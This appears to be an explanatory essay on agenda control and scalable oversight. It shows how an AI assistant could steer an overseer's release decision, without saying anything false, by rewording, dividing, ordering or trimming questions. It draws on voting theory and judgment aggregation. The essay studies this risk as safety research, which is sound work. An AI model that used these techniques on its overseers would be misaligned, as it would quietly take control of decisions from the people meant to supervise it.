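# How an AI assistant can shape conclusions by restating or dividing the question

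## Restating, dividing and ordering a question

Agenda control is influence over a decision through the choice and order of questions and options, without changing the decision-maker's evidence or preferences. Political scientists developed the idea for committees and legislatures. It matters in AI safety because of scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer is the person, panel or weaker model whose judgment is meant to settle the matter. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes two approaches to scalable oversight: AI assistance, where a model helps a person find flaws in difficult work, and task decomposition, where someone splits a large task into smaller ones. In both, the overseer may end up answering a question that an AI assistant has reworded or divided.

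For example, an overseer at an AI company might ask an AI assistant, "Should we release this system?" The assistant restates this as "Is there evidence that the system is dangerous?" and accurately reports that the company's tests found none. The overseer approves the release.

If the evidence in such a case clearly shows that the system is safe or that it is dangerous, both questions will usually lead to the same decision. If the evidence is too thin to show either, they lead to different decisions. A cautious overseer who answers the original question will hold the system back until someone makes a case for releasing it. The answer to the restated question is "no", which sounds like permission to release it. The assistant has reported nothing false, but it has moved the burden of proof from the people who want to release the system to the people who might object. The restated question also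 leaves out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of waiting. A different restatement, "Is there evidence that the system is safe?", would put the burden on the people who want release, and that shift would be just as easy to miss.

The shift can also be described as a change in what happens by default. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled votes on public spending in which an agenda setter makes a proposal and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back takes effect, such as zero spending or last year's budget. The law generally fixes that fall-back, so the setter cannot change it. In the release example, nothing fixes the fall-back, so restating the question can change it. If the overseer cannot decide, the system stays in the laboratory under the original question but is released under the restatement.

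### Four operations on the release question

Besides restating a question, an assistant can choose the options, divide the question into subquestions, and decide what comes first.

Suppose the assistant offers two options, release now or cancel the project, and leaves out a trial with a few hundred vetted users and a six-week delay for more tests. An overseer who thinks cancellation absurd will freely choose release. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) examines how the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 settled on a way to choose the president. It distinguishes the alternatives the delegates considered from the larger set of feasible ones, and those from the still larger set of possible ones. The present method, with popularly elected electors, did not occur to anyone at the Convention, though the delegates rejected something very like it. Similarly, the limited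 trial is feasible, but the overseer can't choose it because it isn't among the options offered.

An assistant can divide the question of whether to release a system into smaller ones, whose answers the overseer then combines. The subquestions might be whether the system passed the cybersecurity tests, whether it passed the biology tests, and whether it refuses harmful requests. If the truthful answer to all three is yes, the case for release looks strong, even though no subquestion covers the long unsupervised tasks that customers will give the system. Grouping can also affect the conclusion when nothing is missing. If four subquestions concern commercial benefits and one concerns risk, an overseer who weighs them equally gives risk a fifth of the total weight without having decided that it should get that much.

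Order matters most when an early answer keeps a later question from being asked. For example, an assistant might first ask "Did any test reveal serious harm?" and, if the answer is no, move on to launch dates. The conversation could then end before the assistant asks "What did we not test?", even though the answer might have changed the decision.

In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes a user looking for a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they want meat or fish, whether they prefer somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. The user still makes the final choice, but the assistant has determined which options come up and in what order. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) treat each such question as a partition, which divides all the available options into groups that do not overlap. The user in their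 model picks the group with the highest average value, so a single question can eliminate an excellent restaurant if it is grouped with several poor ones.

### Neither lying nor open persuasion

Agenda control requires neither a false report nor an argument. The assistant would be lying if it reported a clean result on a test the system had failed. It would be persuading openly if it recommended release and gave its reasons, and the overseer would know which way it leaned and could discount its arguments.

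The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for this kind of influence. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, define it as manipulating the structure of issues for political advantage. Riker contrasted it with rhetoric, which is persuasion. In heresthetic, he wrote, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all" (quoted in Tulis, 1991, *Comment*).

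His account of 1787 shows how this can work. The delegates debated all summer how to choose a president, and three times they adopted election by the national legislature. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina moved that the two houses should elect the president by joint ballot. The motion passed by seven states to four. But the small states had won equal votes in the Senate only weeks before, and in a joint ballot the larger house would outvote the Senate. The method of choosing a president now also affected the power of the large states. Connecticut and New Jersey, which had backed legislative election on 26 July, switched to electors. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted the president independent of the legislature, proposed electors twice that day. He lost by five to six the first time and tied the second. The delegates sent the deadlock (strictly a voting cycle, in which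 no option could beat all the others) to a committee. The committee proposed the electoral college, which passed by nine states to two.

Riker thought that legislative election would probably have survived if Rutledge had not proposed the joint ballot. No one had to persuade Connecticut's delegates that electors choose better presidents, because the joint ballot gave them a different reason for their vote, one they already held. Rutledge had helped defeat the method he himself favoured, which shows that people who change a question do not always foresee the effect.

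Heresthetic and rhetoric are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Riker credits the victory to the winners' rhetorical skill as well as their heresthetical skill, and he acknowledges that he is inferring that Morris put the committee's compromise together. Tulis complains that Riker limits rhetoric's persuasive power to winning citizens' votes and classifies other kinds of winning as heresthetic.

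Riker's delegates wanted to win, but an assistant may reword a question out of habit or because the new version is easier to answer. This shifts the burden of proof whatever the motive. Rewording also comes closer to lying when the assistant presents its version as equivalent to the original. If it introduces "Is there evidence that the system is dangerous?" with "in other words", it falsely claims that the two questions mean the same thing. An overseer who checks only the assistant's reports about the system will not catch that false claim.

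### Three meanings of agenda setting

Researchers use "agenda setting" for different things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

In the study of voting, the term refers to who decides which motions reach the floor and in what order. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of the case of a real flying club, a large one whose members had to decide by majority vote which aircraft to own. It concludes that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. In the release example, that person would be a chair who calls the vote on "release now" before the vote on "release to vetted users".

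In the study of mass media, agenda setting is the link between how much coverage an issue gets and how important the audience thinks it is. It doesn't involve control over a vote. If the assistant's briefings mention a competitor's launch every morning, the overseer may come to regard speed as the main issue, whatever question she later has to answer.

Framing is the way a communicator presents an issue that is already under discussion. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, describe the difference between media agenda setting and framing as the difference between "whether we think about an issue and how we think about ..." In their account, agenda setting works because coverage makes an issue easier to recall, while framing works by suggesting that one idea applies to another, as when a news story presents tax policy as a matter of unemployment. Some scholars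 reject this distinction, including the communication researcher Maxwell McCombs, who regards framing as a refined form of agenda setting.

"Framing" can refer to equivalence frames or emphasis frames. Equivalence frames describe the same facts in different words, such as "the system passed 97 of 100 safety tests" and "the system failed 3 of 100 safety tests." An emphasis frame gives some facts more attention than others. A report that dwells on the passes and says little about the untested tasks gives the overseer different information as well as different wording. Scheufele and Tewksbury object to studies that do not separate the two. They argue that presenting an issue in terms of financial risks in one version and social consequences in another tests the effect of different content, and that if this counts as framing, so does most persuasion.

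### Who shapes the question in debate, consultancy and amplification

AI safety researchers have proposed several ways for a weak overseer to supervise a strong system. In each, someone other than the overseer can influence the question, though at a different point in the process.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two agents see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy. After training, users can take an agent's answer without running the debate.

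The debaters are given the question, but they choose the answers and the line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge is now ruling on passport processing, and the debate will not turn to beaches or weather. Debate is designed to narrow in this way. One line of argument, chosen by two strong opponents, is supposed to stand in for a tree of arguments too large for any human to read, and a debater who switches to another line loses.

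Some questions have a natural division. In a debate about how many primes lie below some large number, one debater states the total and the total for the lower half. The other says which half contains an error, and they keep halving until a single number remains for the judge to check. A question like "Should we release this system?" has no natural division, so one of the debaters has to propose the parts.

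In consultancy, a single expert argues to a judge without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for testing debate. Judges chose between two possible answers to hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one answer, which was correct half of the time, and could show the judge short verbatim quotations. They took turns until the judge chose to stop. With human experts, judges were right 74% of the time in consultancy and 84% in debate. The same study found no difference when GPT-4 played the experts, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate outperformed consultancy across five types of judge.

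The questions and both answers in the reading experiment came from an existing dataset, so the consultant could not reword them. He did control the evidence, though each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Judges also incurred a small penalty for every extra round. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, before the debaters could answer the judge's final reasoning.

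*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In ordinary use, though, the user types the question, and the assistant can restate it before arguing for an answer. The assistant could not do this in the setting that produced the 74%, because a dataset fixed the question.

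Amplification divides a hard question into smaller ones. In the version that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes, a human expert identifies useful subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the expert uses those answers to decide how to answer the original question. The system then trains on the results, becomes more capable, and helps with the next round. The human both divides the question and combines the answers, which matters because the method has no outside measure of a good answer. The only standard is how the human combines the answers, and that step usually involves values as well as facts.

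*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that developers may also train systems to find good subquestions and to combine the answers, instead of leaving these jobs to a human. The overseer then no longer decides how the question is divided. If the system also combines the answers, the human standard applies only to the extent that the system learned it.

### Three views and four disputed points

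People disagree about how much this should worry an overseer. One view, rooted in voting theory, is that whoever controls the agenda controls the outcome. An assistant that words and divides the overseer's questions would then hold most of the real power, no matter who signs the decision. A more hopeful view is that overseers can guard against this by fixing the question and the meaning of its terms before the argument starts, and by letting an opposing AI attack a slanted division. A third view is that guidance is unavoidable, because somebody has to turn "Should we release this system?" into something a person can answer, and every version places the burden of proof somewhere. On this view, it is sensible to judge the guidance by where it leads.

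These views differ on four points. The first is whether wording and grouping change people's judgments when the facts stay the same, and the second is how far an assistant can steer someone who keeps the final choice. It is also unclear whether an opponent with a competing frame cancels the effect of the original frame or adds a second distortion, and whether anyone can detect a misleading breakdown when every subanswer in it is true. The position of those who trust rules and rivals depends on opponents being effective and bad breakdowns being detectable. The position of those who equate the agenda with the outcome depends on steering being strong even when the overseer is attentive and can refuse. People who accept guidance can also accept strong steering, but they must explain how an overseer could recognise a good conclusion that she could not reach or check herself.

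## The view that whoever sets the agenda sets the outcome

Voting theorists have shown that a group can lack a stable preference even when each of its members has one. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether to release a new AI system now (A), run a trial with vetted users (B) or delay for more tests (C). The first member wants the system in use and ranks the options A, B, C. The second prefers a careful start and ranks them B, C, A. The third would rather wait, but thinks a trial would leak the system to rivals and earn almost nothing, and so ranks them C, A, B.

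Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the panel chooses, a majority prefers another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

Suppose a chair puts two of the options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third. If the panel begins with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it begins with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it begins with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The option the chair holds back until last always wins, because the only option that could have beaten it has already lost. The chair only has to know the three rankings to exploit this.

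Many groups have no such cycle. If the third member ranked the options C, B, A, then B would beat both A and C and would win in whatever order the chair held the votes. B would be a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote. There is some evidence that committees find stable options when they exist. *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) reports experiments with committees under simple majority rule and under closed rules, which restrict amendments. In all cases the core, the set of options that nothing else can beat, predicted the committees' choices fairly well.

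A Condorcet winner, an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, can't win if the chair leaves it off the agenda. An option that no other can beat may also be impossible to reach by voting. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes four voters and five options, with three votes needed to replace one option with another. Four of the options form a cycle. The fifth ties two to two with each of them, so the group can't vote to leave it and will end there only if it started there.

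### Voters who look ahead

So far each panel member has voted for whichever of the two options she preferred. Suppose instead that the members think ahead. In a first vote between A and B, the first member sees that A would then lose to C, her least favorite, while B would beat C. She votes for B even though she prefers A. B wins both votes, so a chair who saved C for the second vote to make it win has failed.

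But the chair can think ahead too. The table gives the winner under each order.

| First vote | Option held back | Winner if members back their preference | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

Each order still produces a different winner. A chair who wants C and expects the members to look ahead should hold back A.

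Voters' foresight constrains the chair more when there are many options and she must announce the whole agenda in advance. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that she then cannot obtain any option that the status quo "covers", meaning that the status quo beats both that option and everything that option beats. For some years this looked like a serious limit on agenda control.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that the limit largely disappears if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In their example, the current policy is z. From best to worst, the chair ranks the policies w, x, y, z, and the three voters rank them z, w, x, y; x, y, z, w; and y, z, w, x. With a fixed agenda and voters who look ahead, the best the chair could get is x. With three rounds of proposals that she can adapt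 after each vote, she gets w, even though every voter prefers z to w.

She starts by proposing y. The voters know that in each remaining round she will propose her favorite of the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. If they accept y, she will move them to x and then to w. If they reject it, she still has two rounds, and she will move them from z to y and then to x. The first vote therefore decides whether they end at w or x. Two of the three voters prefer w, so they approve y.

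Given enough rounds, the chair can get her favourite policy from any starting point if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. If the majority's preferences contain no cycle, that condition holds only when her favourite is already the Condorcet winner. A deadline also matters. The chair has much less power in earlier models, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which the group can always reconsider. An AI assistant that picks its next question after hearing the last answer resembles a chair who picks each proposal after seeing the last vote. Safeguards designed for an agenda announced in advance may not work against such an assistant.

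### From three options to almost any policy

Real policies usually differ by degree and in more than one respect, such as how many people get access to a system and how long testing lasts. If each combination is a point on a map, a voter can be modeled as having an ideal point and preferring whichever policy lies closer to it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, unless some policy is unbeatable, a sequence of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result well beyond preferences based on distance. It is enough that each voter's preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. An agenda can then lead to virtually any policy, including one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

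The theorem matters because unbeatable policies are rare. Along a single dimension there normally is one. If voters disagree only about the length of testing, for example, the median voter's preferred length beats every other. In two dimensions, a median line is one with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and an unbeatable policy exists only if every median line passes through it. That requires an unlikely symmetry in what people want. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, showed that for smooth preferences in general, there is almost never an unbeatable policy in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or in three or more if it is even. One dimension above these thresholds, there are almost always cycles that pass arbitrarily close to every policy.

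*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses reflections to explain the geometry. Suppose three voters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each two units from the centre, where the policy starts. Any two voters will accept a move straight across the side that joins them if the new policy stops just short of the old one's mirror image, because it is then slightly closer to both voters. The chair's first proposal can therefore move the policy almost two units from the centre. She can then reflect the new policy across a different pair's side, which takes it to almost 3.5 units, and then across the remaining pair's side, which takes it to almost 5.3.

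All three voters now like the policy less than the one they began with, although a majority approved every step. The policy is now so far from the centre that a majority will prefer any policy more than two units closer to it. The chair can therefore use a fourth vote to move the group to any policy she chooses within three units of the centre, including each voter's ideal and many policies that none of them would have proposed.

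The triangle is an easy case for the chair because its voters are so far from agreeing on a centre. Feld and colleagues measure this disagreement with the "yolk", the smallest circle that every median line crosses or touches. Its radius is 1 in the triangle and 0 when an unbeatable policy exists. A winning proposal can be at most two radii farther from the yolk's centre than the current policy. If the radius were 0.05, moving the policy five units outward would take at least fifty votes, so a chair with time for six may not be able to follow the path that the theorem proves exists. The chair must also know everyone's preferences, and the voters must switch for the slightest improvement without considering the next vote. McKelvey recognised most of these limits himself.

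Rules can further limit the agenda setter's power. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, answered McKelvey by considering votes on one dimension at a time. Each dimension then has a median position that no other position on it can defeat, so the policy becomes stable. Someone still has to decide what counts as a dimension, and voting issue by issue causes its own problems when the issues are logically connected. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure that selects the Condorcet winner in a single round of voting, though in a simple setting where everyone knows how the members' preferred options are distributed. Fiorina and Shepsle caution against treating any such rule as final, because people who lose under it have an incentive to change it, introduce new options, or move the decision to another body.

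### A single proposal and a bad fallback

In Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, the status quo normally enters the voting last. The winner of the earlier votes must then beat it, so the chair can do no better than to offer her favourite among the policies that would beat the status quo directly against it. Romer and Rosenthal modelled this take-it-or-leave-it situation, which gives the chair considerable power even when majority preferences don't cycle.

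Suppose a school board wants as large a budget as possible, the median voter's ideal is 10 million dollars, and the budget will be 4 million if voters reject the board's proposal. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, 16 million is as bad for her as 4 million, since each is 6 million from her ideal. The board can therefore get any budget up to 16 million passed. She would much rather have 10 million, but the board never proposes it, and she can't keep voting no until someone does.

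The worse the fallback, the more the board can get. With a fallback of zero it can get 20 million, and with a fallback of 8 million only 12. If the fallback is 10 million or more, a majority will reject any increase and the board gets only the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the board can impose some taxes without asking them, a result they call paradoxical. In this example, the median voter ends up 2 million from her ideal if the board can spend 8 million without a vote, and 10 million away if it needs approval for every dollar.

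They suggested Oregon's school districts as a test. By law, each district could levy an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, without a referendum. Fallbacks therefore varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current spending.

### Agenda control in actual committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on their own flying club when it voted on which aircraft to buy for its fleet. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* describes the situation before the vote. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, members held strong and conflicting opinions, and the club would meet once to settle the matter. Plott and Levine designed an agenda to lead the club to the fleet they favoured, and the club chose that fleet.

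One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, but experiments can compare outcomes under different agendas. In the working paper behind the article, Levine and Plott (1975) report several series of experiments alongside the club's vote. In the published article, they conclude that they do not yet know how far the agenda's power over a decision extends or exactly which principles produce it.

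Groups also seem to tolerate a chair who uses this power. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals, with a chair choosing the order. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, and chairs arranged the order to suit themselves. The other members punished the chairs only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

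### Sorting candidates into groups

A chair can also determine a result by deciding which candidates compete with each other first. In *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014) credit John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick with introducing the formal study of "control" in 1992. The chair in the 1992 work knows every voter's preferences and cannot change them, but she can add, delete or partition voters or candidates. In one kind of partition, she divides the candidates into two groups, the voters choose a winner from each, and the two winners meet in a final.

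With three options, this is the panel's problem again, since putting A and B in one group and C in the other amounts to holding C back. With more options, the chair has more room to influence the outcome. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) studies candidates arranged in a circle, with each voter's ranking starting at some candidate and running clockwise. Suppose there are 14 candidates and 14 voters, and each voter's ranking starts at a different candidate. Candidate 1 looks hopeless, because 13 of the 14 voters prefer candidate 14 to it.

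The chair puts candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in one group and the rest in the other. In the first group, candidate 1 wins with five votes, from the voters whose rankings start at 11, 12, 13, 14 and 1, and nobody else gets more than two. In the second group, candidate 5 wins with five votes, and candidate 14 is eliminated with one. Candidate 1 then beats candidate 5 in the final by ten votes to four. Shifting both groups one place round the circle would elect candidate 2 instead, and further shifts would elect each of the other candidates in turn.

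The method also works when the chair has not seen the ballots. De Santis and colleagues simulated elections with 30 candidates and 51 voters, who had circular preferences with random starting points. In more than 91% of these elections, a chair could have made any of the 30 candidates win just by regrouping. They chose circular preferences as an extreme case rather than a model of real voters, so the figure is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate.

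Milder disagreement can still be enough, because a Condorcet winner may lose inside its group. Suppose nine voters choose among three candidates in one group. Four voters rank X first, three rank Y first, and all seven rank a compromise candidate second. The other two rank the compromise first. The compromise would beat X by five to four and Y by six to three, but it comes last in the group because it gets only two first-choice votes.

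Some theorists hoped that controlling the outcome would require too much computation for the chair. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, found a voting rule under which the winner is easy to compute but working out how to vote strategically is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. Their 1992 paper showed that a chair can face the same difficulty under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most votes wins, when looking for a partition of the candidates that elects the chair's favourite.

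That kind of hardness protects an election with many candidates from a chair who needs a method that always works. It gives little protection to an overseer with a short list, because there are only 511 ways to divide ten options into two groups and a computer can check them all almost instantly. It also doesn't help when preferences follow a known pattern, as they do on the circle, where the chair can follow a known procedure instead of searching. Nor does it prevent accidents, since an assistant that sorts options into convenient groups may produce a distorting partition without searching for one.

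### One overseer instead of a committee

Most of these results depend on disagreement between voters, but an overseer is often one person. If she ranks the trial above delay and delay above release, and keeps to that ranking, she will end with the trial in whatever order an assistant presents the pairs. McKelvey's path can't take her to an option she likes less than the one she started with, because she accepts each step only if she prefers it to the last. For an overseer like this, the claim that the agenda determines the outcome is false if "agenda" means only the order of pairwise choices.

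The view remains true of options that the assistant leaves out, and of the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal's result doesn't require a group, since the argument about the median voter would be the same if she were the only voter. For example, an overseer might think ten weeks of testing ideal but have to wait sixteen if she rejects the assistant's plan. If she dislikes too much testing as much as too little, she will accept a plan with only four weeks. This can happen even though her preferences are consistent and the assistant says nothing false.

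In other cases the overseer really is a group. Developers who train AI systems on human judgments often ask several raters which of two answers is better and go with the majority. If three raters rank three answers the way the panel ranked its options, the winning answer depends on which pair they compare first. A developer who collects all three comparisons will see the cycle, but one who saves money by dropping the loser of the first comparison will see what looks like a clear winner.

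A single person can also behave like a committee when she weighs several criteria. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this with 62 college students and three hypothetical marriage partners. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in looks, and z, x, y in wealth. The students chose between two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed this to their picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. That is majority rule with criteria in place of voters, and the three orderings have the same structure as the panel's. An overseer who judges a release by safety, revenue and fairness to users could form circular preferences in the same way.

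It is less clear how often this happens. Almost three quarters of May's students did not cycle, and some who did may have been close to indifferent with no way of saying so. A few years later, the sociologist Arnold Rose showed 74 students every pair from a list of 13 crimes, asked which crime in each pair was more serious, and asked again two months later. Nearly all the students made some circular choices, but more than 90% of the circles from the first round did not recur in the second, and Rose attributed them to carelessness. Cycles are more common when someone designs the options to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after allowing for random error. An assistant that selects the options could also produce cycles, on purpose or not.

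Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, work out how far such a person could go wrong. They assume that she has an ideal point for each perspective and chooses whichever option is closer to most of them. She then has a "shell", which corresponds to a committee's yolk, and she always prefers an option that is closer to the shell's centre by more than two of its radii. If three options form an equilateral triangle, she can cycle among them only when the triangle's centre lies within two radii of the shell's centre. When her criteria mostly agree, the shell is small, and the order of questions can sway her only between options that she finds about equally good. The shell is large if criteria such as safety and revenue conflict strongly, and the order can then make a substantial difference. May's students never saw all three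 partners together. An overseer who has compared A with B, and the winner with C, can still ask for the remaining comparison.

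## How dividing a question can reverse the verdict

An agenda can also be a list of claims for a group to accept or reject. Claims can imply or contradict one another, so a group's answers to some of them limit how it can consistently answer the rest. Researchers call the study of such decisions judgment aggregation. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) traces interest in it to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied how courts with several judges reach a verdict.

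In her version of their puzzle, three judges hear a suit over a contract. The plaintiff wins if there was a contract and the defendant breached it, and loses otherwise. The third judge finds that there was no contract, but thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached one.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Does the plaintiff win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
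| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This result, called the doctrinal paradox, arises because a different majority accepts each premise, and only the first judge belongs to both majorities.

The court can avoid the contradiction in two ways. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach and derive the verdict from the results, so the plaintiff wins. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the verdict, and the defendant wins. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore decides the case without changing any judge's mind.

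With more premises, dividing the question can reverse even a unanimous verdict. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to release an AI system, and each has found one serious flaw in a different area: the first in its cybersecurity, the second in its answers to biology questions, and the third in its behaviour on long unsupervised tasks. Each thinks the other two areas are fine. If an assistant divides the question by area, the panel will vote two to one that each area is fine. The premise-based procedure then clears a system that all three reviewers would have refused to release.

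### Replacing the question

A chair can take a question off the agenda and have the group vote on other questions whose answers settle it. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although two of the board's three members think they won't. The chair replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would bring inflation. One sceptic expects no growth but accepts that growth would bring inflation. The other expects growth but denies that it would bring inflation. The third member accepts both claims, so each passes by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

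The chair took a risk, because a board that rejected growth would have taken no position on prices. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, describes a manipulation without that risk. Suppose a cabinet has three equal camps. The first thinks that the country can afford a budget deficit and should spend more on education, the second accepts the deficit but not the spending, and the third rejects both. A direct vote on the spending fails. The chair instead asks whether the country can afford a deficit, and whether education spending should rise if, and only if, it can. The first two camps accept the deficit. The first and third accept the link, because the first accepts both the deficit and the spending and the third rejects both. Together, these two answers commit the cabinet to the spending. Any pair of answers to the chair's questions would have settled whether to raise spending, so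 he can truthfully say that they decide the same issues as separate questions about the deficit and the spending.

An assistant could reverse the verdict of a panel of overseers by proposing a criterion, such as "release if, and only if, the tests cover the main risks", and then asking whether the tests cover them. Agreeing on a criterion first is often good practice, but a panel can adopt the criterion and find that the system meets it even though most panel members oppose release.

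### Deciding claims in order

Groups often take claims one at a time and treat earlier answers as settled. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) models this process with a decision-maker who first checks whether the claims she has already accepted imply the new claim or its negation. If they do, she accepts whichever they imply; otherwise, she follows her own inclination. The process is path-dependent if a different order would lead to a different result.

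List gives the example of a government with three members. All agree that raising spending on education, health and defence together requires raising taxes. Each member wants a different two of the three increases, and none wants higher taxes. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass by two to one, and the government must then accept a tax rise that every member opposes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve the increases for education and health, and then have to turn down the one for defence, although two of the three want it. Whichever of the four majority views comes up last has to give way, so a chair can make the group abandon a view by scheduling it last. In a Condorcet cycle, a chair would instead schedule last the option she wants to win.

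List proves that the order in which claims are considered can change whether a claim is accepted or denied if, and only if, some of the decision-maker's inclinations imply the claim and others imply its negation. People can in principle avoid such conflicts, but groups can't always do so, even if every member is perfectly consistent. If a group decides its inclination on each claim by the same method of counting, gives every member equal weight, and must reach a decision on everything, the order will affect the result for some combinations of opinions.

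### Rules that no agenda could sway

Dietrich (2016) examines what a voting rule would have to be like for the choice of agenda not to matter, assuming that the members' own opinions stay the same whatever the agenda. The paper defines three kinds of insensitivity. Basic insensitivity means that the group reaches the same judgment on a claim under every agenda that lists it. Full insensitivity extends this to claims that an agenda doesn't list but always settles by implication. The cabinet's vote fails the full test, because the cabinet rejects the education spending in a direct vote but accepts it by implication under the reworded agenda. Focal insensitivity also covers listed and implied claims, but only those that every member accepts. The vote by the three reviewers fails even this test, because they all believe that the system has a serious flaw and voting area by area reverses that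 judgment.

Basic insensitivity requires propositionwise aggregation, also called independence, which means the group's judgment on a claim may depend only on the members' judgments on that claim. It also requires the rules for different agendas to fit together. Focal insensitivity requires the group to respect implicit consensus, so that whatever follows from every member's judgments also follows from the group's. This strong demand is equivalent to requiring that the group's full set of answers always match some member's full set, though which member it matches can vary from case to case.

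Dietrich then proves that the two requirements almost always conflict. The theorem covers groups of at least three and rules that accept any consistent and complete set of judgments from each member and return a consistent and complete set for the group. All such rules that aggregate propositionwise and respect implicit consensus are dictatorial if and only if the agenda is neither nested nor tiny. A dictatorial rule always adopts the judgments of one fixed member.

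A tiny agenda has at most two issues, where an issue is a claim and its negation. In a nested agenda, the claims form a chain in which each implies the next. For example, "testing should last at least twelve weeks" implies "at least eight", which implies "at least four". Majority voting works on such a chain because each member has a single cut-off and the median member's answers win. Few practical questions have this form. The court's agenda, with two premises and a conclusion, is neither nested nor tiny, so the theorem applies to it. An earlier theorem used a weaker condition, that the group adopts a complete set of judgments if every member shares it. That condition forces dictatorship for rankings of three or more options, where Condorcet cycles arise, but not for the court.

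Full insensitivity is even harder to achieve. When an agenda has two or more issues, the only rules that satisfy it are dictatorships and rules that give the same answer whatever the members think.

One way to resist the theorem is to question the consensus requirement. Klaus Nehring, an economist, has argued that a group need not respect unanimous support for an artificial "either this or that" claim when its members hold it for unrelated reasons. This argument is persuasive for some claims, but not in the case of the three reviewers, because it would be odd to release a system that none of them considers safe, even though their reasons are unrelated.

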